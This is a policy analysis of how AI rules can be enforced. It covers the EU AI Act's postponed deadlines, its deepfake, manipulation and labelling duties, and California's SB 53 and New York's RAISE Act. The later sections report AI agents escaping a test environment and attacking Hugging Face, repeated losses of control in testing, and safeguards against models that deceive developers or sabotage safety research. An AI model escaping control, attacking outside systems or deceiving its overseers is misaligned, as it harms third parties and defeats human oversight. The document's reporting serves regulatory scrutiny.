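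The mechanism could only bring the duties forward from their latest dates. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the duties for hiring software on 1 September 2027 and for medical devices on 1 March 2028. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have had no effect on either, because both latest dates would have passed before the six- and twelve-month periods ended.

### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

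Parliament and the Council kept the latest dates and dropped the mechanism. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for the listed uses would have started. Those duties now start 16 months later than the original Act provided, and the duties for AI in products start 12 months later.

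EU legislators did not discuss the rejected mechanism in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give their reasons. They did cite a wish to "ensure legal certainty" and avoid further delays, and fixed dates serve both aims. Under the Commission's proposal, a company selling hiring software might have learned its deadline only six months ahead. The deadline would also have depended on whether the Commission considered the available support adequate, which companies and campaigners could have disputed for months.

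The duties now start on fixed dates that only another amendment could change, regardless of whether the standards are ready. The duties for hiring software will start in December 2027, whether the standards are all ready that spring or are late again. The legislators wrote that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, but they set no consequence if it fails to do so.

### Which duties apply when

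The table below lists the Act's main duties and their current dates. The grouping by kind of duty is approximate because one article often contains several kinds.

| Applies from | Duties | Kind of duty | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | Mostly observable | Not requested |
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff knowledge of AI | Record | Not requested |
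| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models: documentation and a summary of training data | Record | Not requested |
| 2 August 2025 | Most capable general-purpose models: assessing and reducing systemic risk | Record and method-dependent | Not requested |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | Mostly observable | Not requested |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban covering sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators already on sale before August 2026 | Mostly observable | Not requested |
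| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems for listed uses: accuracy, robustness, data quality, risk management, documentation and logs | Method-dependent and record | Requested; one cited |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products: largely the same duties | Method-dependent and record | Requested; one cited |

The Omnibus exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

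Legislators took another approach to the duty on staff knowledge, which is hard to measure. The original Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Since the Omnibus, companies only have to take measures that support AI literacy, and the law explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. An authority can now ask what the company did and look at the training records. Legislators said they wanted to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones, but the change also made a breach easier to prove, although it requires less of companies.

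### Do missing standards explain the pattern?

The table seems at first to support the idea that duties have to wait for standards. The duties that apply now are mostly ones an authority can check by watching or reading, and most of the duties that need a test method have been postponed.

The absence of standards was not enough to postpone a duty. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including the duty to reduce systemic risk, which is at least as hard to measure as the accuracy of hiring software. Yet as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relies instead on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

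Many of the postponed duties also need no test method. An authority can see whether a company has written technical documentation or kept logs, and it could have started with companies that had neither. Legislators postponed these duties along with the accuracy requirement because they moved whole sections of the Act. The original 2024 Act had already scheduled the high-risk duties last, before anyone had missed a deadline for the standards, so the late standards can explain only the extra months.

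In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council also blamed the member states, which had been slow to set up national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. This doesn't fully explain the postponements either, because the bans and most of the transparency duties also depend on national authorities, and the legislators left almost all of those dates unchanged. The one exception gave companies that already had content generators on sale four more months to add machine-readable marking.

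Providers of hiring software assess their own systems, so a shortage of notified bodies can't explain the delay for that software either. The shortage matters more for biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus therefore allows notified bodies that already work under the laws on those products to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This arrangement ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties start, so the bodies will need designation under the AI Act by then.

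The postponement probably resulted from several gaps at once. High-risk providers faced the longest list of duties while the standards, many of the authorities and some of the notified bodies were missing. Missing standards were a large part of the case for postponement, but legislators also chose to treat duties the same way whether compliance was easy or hard to prove.

### The dispute over the postponement

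Supporters of the postponement point to cost and uneven enforcement. The legislators wrote that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that starting in August 2026 risked a significant increase in costs. Without a standard, for example, a ten-person company that sells hiring software in five countries would have to choose its own measure of accuracy, pay for tests and document them. Five authorities might then judge the same results differently, and the company may have to redo much of the work when the standard arrives.

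Opponents can reply that the duties do not depend on the standards. Companies have known the text of the law since July 2024, and a company that can't say how accurate its hiring software is has a problem whether or not a standard exists. Authorities could also start by ordering companies to correct their products and keep fines for clear cases. This argument is good for large companies with lawyers and testing staff, but weaker for a company of ten people, because winning a dispute over an unclear duty can cost more than complying with it.

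The other objection is that an applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 cannot rely on the Act's accuracy requirement. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but neither requires a provider to show that its system is accurate enough before selling it.

The postponement can also leave some systems exempt after the new dates. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the high-risk duties start, it may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start. Supporters can answer that AI products change often, so many will soon lose the exemption. But the exemption also gives companies a reason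 to keep an old design, even when a new one would be safer.

Companies help write the standards and gain time when they are late, so some critics also fear that postponing the duties encourages further delay. The Commission's proposal would have strengthened this incentive, because finishing the standards early could have started the duties early. With fixed dates, finishing early does not bring the duties forward. Nothing in the Ombudsman's summary or the Commission's account suggests that anyone slowed the drafting on purpose, and CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure to speed it up. Still, the legislators have already postponed the duties once because the standards were late, and a company that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare.

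The legislators could have let the duties to keep logs and write documentation start in August 2026 and delayed only the requirements that need an agreed test. Even without a standard, a company can describe what its system is for, what data it used and which tests it ran, and an authority investigating a complaint in 2027 would have had that documentation to examine. Companies would have objected that they cannot properly document a system's accuracy before they know which measure counts, and that they would have to rewrite the documents later, but this is true of only some of the documentation.

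## Bans and labelling duties checked by watching what a system does

When EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, they barely changed the dates for its bans (Article 5) and transparency duties (Article 50). An authority can enforce much of both articles by using a product and recording what it does, although a few of the duties require measurement.

Member states had to designate their authorities and adopt penalties by August 2025, six months after the original bans began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcement on 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

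A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for missing machine-readable marks is €15 million or 3 percent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and the same limit applies to the rest of Article 50. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice, and one with a turnover of €1 million up to €70,000.

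| Duty | What an inspector examines | What is hardest to prove | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | What a new user sees and hears first | That it was not obvious anyway | €15 million or 3% |
| Deepfakes must carry a visible label | The published image, video or audio | That AI made or altered it | €15 million or 3% |
| No emotion recognition at work | Screens, settings, manuals and contracts | That the output describes an emotion | €35 million or 7% |
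| No harmful manipulation | The technique and how users behaved | That it changed decisions and led to harm | €35 million or 7% |
| No systems intended for sexual deepfakes | What the site offers and produces | Who runs the site | €35 million or 7% |
| No other systems that readily make them without adequate safeguards | Output from many requests | That the safeguards were inadequate | €35 million or 7% |
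| AI-made content must carry machine-readable marks | Fresh files, using a detector | That the marks are reliable enough | €15 million or 3% |

### A chatbot that does not identify itself

A provider of an AI system that talks to people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this is obvious. If a shop's customer-service assistant introduces itself as "Emma from the returns team" and no notice appears, a screen recording gives an inspector nearly all the evidence needed to prove a breach.

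The company's best defence is that any customer would have known they were talking to an AI. According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), guidelines that the Commission published in July 2026 judge this by the average consumer, a standard from EU consumer law. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders. The guidance leaves some cases open, such as a companion app that tells users once, when they open an account, and never again in a year of daily conversation. A judge can still decide such a case by reading the conversations, much as courts decide whether an advertisement misleads.

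### Emotion recognition at work

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose a call centre uses software that listens to its staff and shows a supervisor the word "irritated" next to an employee's name. Someone who rings the call centre cannot see this, so an authority will usually need a complaint from an employee, an inspection or the supplier's documents. A photograph of the supervisor's screen, together with the contract for the software, would be strong evidence of a breach.

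The authority does not have to show that the software reads emotions correctly, because the ban applies however accurate the software is. The authority therefore avoids the dispute about accuracy that it would face with most high-risk systems.

Disputes are more likely to be about what counts as an emotion. A supplier may call its output an "engagement score" and deny that engagement is an emotion. The Act treats pain and tiredness as physical states, so a system that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep does not count as emotion recognition. In a disputed case, the inspector can ask how the supplier trained the software. If its developers sorted voice recordings into "angry", "bored" and "happy", renaming the score does little to support the supplier's denial.

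### Manipulation and the need to prove causation

The ban on manipulation is much harder to enforce. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

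An inspector can often observe the technique. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Commission's guidelines give the example of images or text that flash by in a video too quickly for viewers to register consciously. Anyone can find these by stepping through the video frame by frame. The effect on viewers is harder to observe, because it depends on what they would have done without the flashes.

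Suppose that a loan app flashes "borrow now" in its videos. An authority compares 1,000 customers who saw the flashes with 1,000 who saw a clean version, and finds that 60 people in the first group and 50 in the second took out a loan. Even if the flashes had no effect, a gap that large would occur about a third of the time. If each group had 100,000 people, and they took out 6,000 and 5,000 loans, there would be little doubt that the flashes increased borrowing, but nobody could tell which 1,000 loans they had caused. The authority would still have to show that the extra loans did significant harm, or were likely to.

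The authority therefore needs a method for choosing the groups, measuring the difference and deciding how much harm is significant. The wording of the ban helps a little because it lets the authority act on likely harm, before a borrower is ruined. The company's own tests may help more, since online businesses routinely compare two versions of a product on their customers before choosing one. An internal report showing that the flashes raised lending by a fifth would give the authority a measurement that the company could hardly dispute.

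### What prompted the ban on sexual deepfakes

Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, including children. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes this as the event that drew the most public attention to a problem that had been growing for years. Many small websites and apps, known as "nudifiers", already turned ordinary photographs into nude ones. X announced changes, but they did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to Politico reporting summarised in *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (BABL AI, 2026). In January, members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act.

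EU law already covered part of the problem. In January, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. That law could apply to Grok because Grok was part of an online platform, but it may not cover a stand-alone nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Otherwise, EU law treated deepfakes mainly as a matter of privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Digital Omnibus, told Euronews that people saw a "lacuna" in the law and took the Omnibus as a chance to fill it. A labelling duty could not fill that gap, because a sexual image made without a person's consent harms them even if it is labelled.

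For the policy brief *Targeted and Ignored* (October 2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. The association was sometimes loose, such as an old search result for content that may never have existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time. For 22 members, they found pages with a link to a nudifier beside the politician's biography or portrait. They criticised the existing rules for taking effect only after the harm and for relying on victims to find and report the images.

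### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to add two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, and has no exception for consent.

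An inspector can judge much of this by looking at the images. According to recital 12, "realistic" describes the person, not the setting, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a real woman on the moon but not a cartoon of her. Changing the background of an existing nude photograph is allowed, but exposing more of the body is not.

Companies that use such a system break the law only if they use it in order to make the forbidden material, so an accidental image is not a breach. Their purpose will often be clear from saved instructions. The Act does not cover private, non-professional use, so a teenager at home who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude is a matter for criminal law.

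For providers, the law distinguishes between systems intended to make the material and systems that lack adequate safeguards where making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An authority needs quite different evidence for each.

### Systems intended to undress people

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers of nudifier sites usually advertise that purpose openly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, describes sites that offer to remove the clothes from people in photographs, and reports that many of these sites can also make an explicit video from a menu of sex acts and poses.

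Recital 12 calls for a system intended for intimate images to have a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person pictured, so an operator's claim that the site serves only consenting adults is not enough. The main safeguard that Mantzarlis found was a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. The user's confirmation is not evidence that the person pictured agreed. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are similarly strict about disclaimers. Paul Weiss reports that, under them, a general clause forbidding high-risk uses does not settle what a product is for if its marketing suggests otherwise.

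Testing such a site raises a legal problem that testing a chatbot does not. To avoid using a real person's photograph, Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a lifelike AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight started to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is good evidence of what the sites do. But the woman was not an identifiable person, so the test images did not fall under the ban, and an operator could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real person.

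Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators either a full view of how the sites process photographs or legal protection for tests with donated photographs. Donated photographs seem to create a difficulty, since an image made with consent is lawful. An inspector could avoid this by not telling the site about the consent. If the site generates a nude image of the donor after requiring only a ticked box, the inspector has shown that the site has no reliable way to check consent.

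Testing whether a system produces child abuse material requires stronger legal protection, because generating the evidence could itself be a crime. The amendment does not prevent authorities and evaluators from testing whether a system complies, where national law gives them a defence.

### General image generators and the state of the art

Many image generators can make sexual deepfakes, though most are not intended for that purpose. The ban covers such a system if the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable, people can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider has seen or heard about.

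An authority can show that an output is reproducible by testing the system. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test that a European watchdog published before the ban applied. Seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, undressed a woman in response to a plain request. If a plain request is enough, the provider can hardly call the result unforeseeable or blame a clever attacker.

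Showing that safeguards are inadequate is easy only when a system has none. Recital 12 lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and letting people report abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the "state of the art" and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden images. The law does not specify an acceptable rate of such images, a set of test requests or a list of state-of-the-art products.

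If one image generator blocks 990 of 1,000 attempts to undress a real person and a competitor's blocks 999, the authority might conclude that the first falls short of the state of the art. Its provider could reply that the authority used unusually devious requests, that the competitor's generator also refuses thousands of harmless medical images, or that ten failures in 1,000 are a sufficient reduction. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of people but that users can get round these blocks, so even the leading companies have no perfect safeguard to measure others against. This part of the ban is a method-dependent duty, even though it appears in a list of outright prohibitions.

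The duty to correct misuse is easier to enforce. An authority could give the provider fair notice by sending it a prompt that reliably produces a forbidden image, then wait a reasonable time and try the prompt again. If the prompt still works a month later and the provider has done nothing about it, the authority has evidence of a failure to correct, without having to calculate how often the system fails overall.

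This works less well for open models, which anyone can download and run, because a provider can quickly repair its website but cannot recall copies from private computers. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a provider releases its system. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies the social effects of AI, supported the ban but asked legislators to keep legitimate uses out of it in its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). Köver reports that the organisation also warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others, since this could hamper research and strengthen the largest companies. Under the new rules, according to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new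 system.

That division is sensible when the modification takes real work, but less convincing if a user can switch off the safeguard with one line of code. Authorities will have to decide whether such a change is "significant". The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidance was final.

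### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

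A day is too short to judge enforcement. An authority has to identify a site's operator, collect evidence and hear the operator's side before it can impose a fine. But some of the delay has little to do with evidence. The Austrian Green party complained that day that Austria had not yet named a competent authority, 16 months after the deadline (Grüne, 2026). Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Germany had given the task to its telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for AI work, according to a newspaper report that Köver cites.

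The Commission first used the Digital Services Act, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding and downloading nudifiers, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. In the announcement, the Commission also directed the public to a complaint tool for systems the AI Office supervises, but it reported no case under the AI Act itself. Paul Weiss lists official investigations into Grok's images by the Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority, all of which began before the ban applied.

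Going through the large companies makes sense because many nudifier operators are small and hard to find. Mantzarlis found that the sites depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms and hosting companies to have their own duties. A fine limited to 7 percent of turnover may do little to deter a small operator who can close one site and open another, so an order to remove the service could matter more.

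The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that are part of a very large online platform. The Office would therefore handle a new case about Grok on X, while national authorities handle most stand-alone sites, where violations are easier to prove but operators are harder to catch. This leaves the Commission largely responsible for the hardest part of the ban, judging the safeguards of general systems, though it can at least apply one approach to the biggest services.

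### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

Article 50 contains two duties for AI-made content, and they need very different checks. A company that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. A provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, for example with a hidden pattern in an image or data attached to the file.

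An inspector can see at once whether a published deepfake has a visible label. The authority must still prove that the content is a deepfake, but it can use ordinary evidence. For example, a politician can testify that she never gave the speech in the video, and the publisher's account with an AI service may contain the original file.

Nobody can see a machine-readable mark, so the inspector needs a detector. If the detector finds nothing in an image from the internet, the provider may never have marked the image, somebody may have removed the mark by taking a screenshot, or the detector may have missed it. The inspector can remove much of this doubt by making new images with the provider's system, saving the original files and checking them with the provider's recommended detector. If these files contain no mark, the breach is about as clear as a missing label.

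Showing that a mark is not good enough is harder. The Act requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. An authority would have to agree with the provider on how much cropping or compression a mark should survive, and in what share of cases. It would also need to know how often the detector finds a mark that isn't there. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of marked images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If 100 of 10,000 images carried the mark, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of the images it flagged would be unmarked.

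### The code of practice and the grace period

The Commission published its voluntary code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content on 10 June 2026, less than two months before Article 50 began to apply. The guidelines on the transparency duties followed on 20 July. Paul Weiss interprets the guidelines to mean that providers should combine several techniques, such as visible labels and data attached to the file, because no single technique is likely to meet all the marking criteria. So an inspector who finds only one technique has reason to ask further questions, but not proof of a breach.

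The grace period for marking, which covered generators on sale before 2 August, ended on 2 December 2026. In March, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* had proposed 2 November. During this period, an authority that found unmarked images first had to establish when the system came onto the market.

Like the code for general-purpose models, this code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Digital Omnibus describes both as having "limited legal effect". The Commission must assess whether following the code is adequate to meet the marking and labelling duties. If it decides not, it may adopt binding common rules. China has already made its labelling standard mandatory.

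Even so, a company that follows the code can cite it as evidence that it took the duty seriously and could not have expected a fine. An authority can also use the code against a company that ignores it, since that company will struggle to argue that measures its competitors have adopted are technically impossible. The company may still use another method, but it will then need its own test results to show that the method works.

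## Reporting, record-keeping and published safety commitments

An authority can often prove that a company broke a record-keeping duty just by showing that a document is missing or late. The AI Act contains several such duties, and California and New York have based their laws for the largest AI developers mainly on them.

A missing document stands out when every covered company must produce it whatever happens. A missing incident report is much harder to notice, because a company must file one only after something has gone wrong, and an authority that never hears of the incident has no reason to look for the report.

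### The AI Act's record duties

The AI Office can ask providers of general-purpose models for their technical documentation. In July 2025, the Commission issued a template for the public summary of training content, with a section for the web domains that supplied the most data. An inspector can spot an empty section in minutes by comparing a summary with the template, but needs inside knowledge to show that a completed section is false.

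Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, generally gives providers 15 days after they learn of an incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Lateness is therefore easier to prove under Article 73. But that article applies to almost nothing yet, because legislators postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

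| Record duty | What an authority checks | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | The documents, on request | Since August 2025 |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | The summary, against the template | Since August 2025 |
| Serious-incident reports for the most capable models (Article 55) | Whether and when a report arrived | Since August 2025 |
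| Technical documentation and logs of high-risk systems (Articles 11 and 12) | The files and stored logs | From December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| Registration of high-risk systems for listed uses (Article 49) | The entry in an EU database | From December 2027 |
| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | The dates of the incident and the report | From December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |

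Providers of general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Logs can help an authority investigate complaints about a high-risk system. The system must record events automatically while it runs, and its provider must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains about hiring software, the logs may show which version ranked the application and what the recruiter saw. Until these duties apply, an authority can obtain logs only if the company has kept them.

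### How SB 53 turns a company's own text into the yardstick

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

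A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

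SB 53 leaves each company to choose its own tests and set its own limit on how dangerous a model may be. Suppose a company's framework promises not to sell any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested its safeguards. If the company's own tests find that a model has this ability and it releases the model without outside testing, the Attorney General needs the framework, the test results and the release date to prove a violation. The company has had fair warning because it wrote the rule itself, as a meat processor does when it sets its own temperature limit. Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, SB 53 makes failing to follow the plan a violation in itself.

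Other documents can help show whether the company kept its promises. With each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

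Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum equals 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

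The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. According to the Midas Project, the framework then required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

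OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents.

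A company can dispute the meaning of safety commitments it wrote itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and an Attorney General could argue for the same approach to these commitments. But the principle of fair notice favours the company, and SB 53 does not settle which principle takes priority.

OpenAI's interpretation also raises the measurement problem again. The company said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI's reading is right, the state would have to prove how autonomous the model was, so enforcing a seemingly simple duty to keep a promise would depend on how autonomy is measured. A promise to have an outside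 firm test every model before release is much easier to enforce than one that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's later lawsuit against OpenAI arose from a different event.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter from several states' attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). But California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting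 threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or bodily injury, one caused by a loss of control and the other by tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars does not fall under any of the four.

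The remaining kind of incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. This kind comes closest to the July attack, but a company and an authority could argue at length about what the test was designed to provoke and how much the risk had increased, and an incident report is easy to check only once they agree that there was an incident.

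Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, having opposed the bill before it became law. California could strengthen the law by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to an outside computer without permission, regardless of the damage. Access logs could prove such an event without any estimate of risk. However, a state office might receive dozens of reports about harmless escapes and overlook the important one.

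The AI Act has a lower threshold. Serious harm to property or to one person's health can be enough, as can a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the attack reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

### Incidents that only the company can see

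SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company that monitors its models badly therefore has more time to report than one that monitors them closely, and may never have to report at all. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the same problem, because it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities once they become aware of them.

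The July attack became known partly because it had an outside victim, but many failures have none. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state could hardly have established that number alone. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it withheld details of all the incidents it knew about.

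California sued on 16 November. The title page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the definitions and deadlines, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines.

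| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training calculations | The same |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Required of large developers by 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
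| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Registration makes the first step of a case easier, because New York will have a list of the companies that must send it documents. The shorter deadline helps only with events that meet the definition of a reportable incident. In New York, too, loss of control and the theft of model weights meet that definition only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not be reportable there either.

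New York is still building the staff to enforce the law. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

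### Empty documents and modest promises

A company can formally meet a record-keeping duty with very little content. Another California law requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, but LawAI notes that it does not specify how detailed the summary must be and contains no enforcement provision. The law is still binding, since a federal court refused in March 2026 to suspend it while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Attorney General could act against a developer that publishes nothing, but would have a harder case against one that publishes three vague paragraphs. The EU's template reduces this problem without any technical standard by listing what a summary must contain.

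SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten subjects. A company could write that it decides case by case whether to use outside assessors. It may also redact trade secrets and security details, although it must generally explain the redactions. It must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check what it left out.

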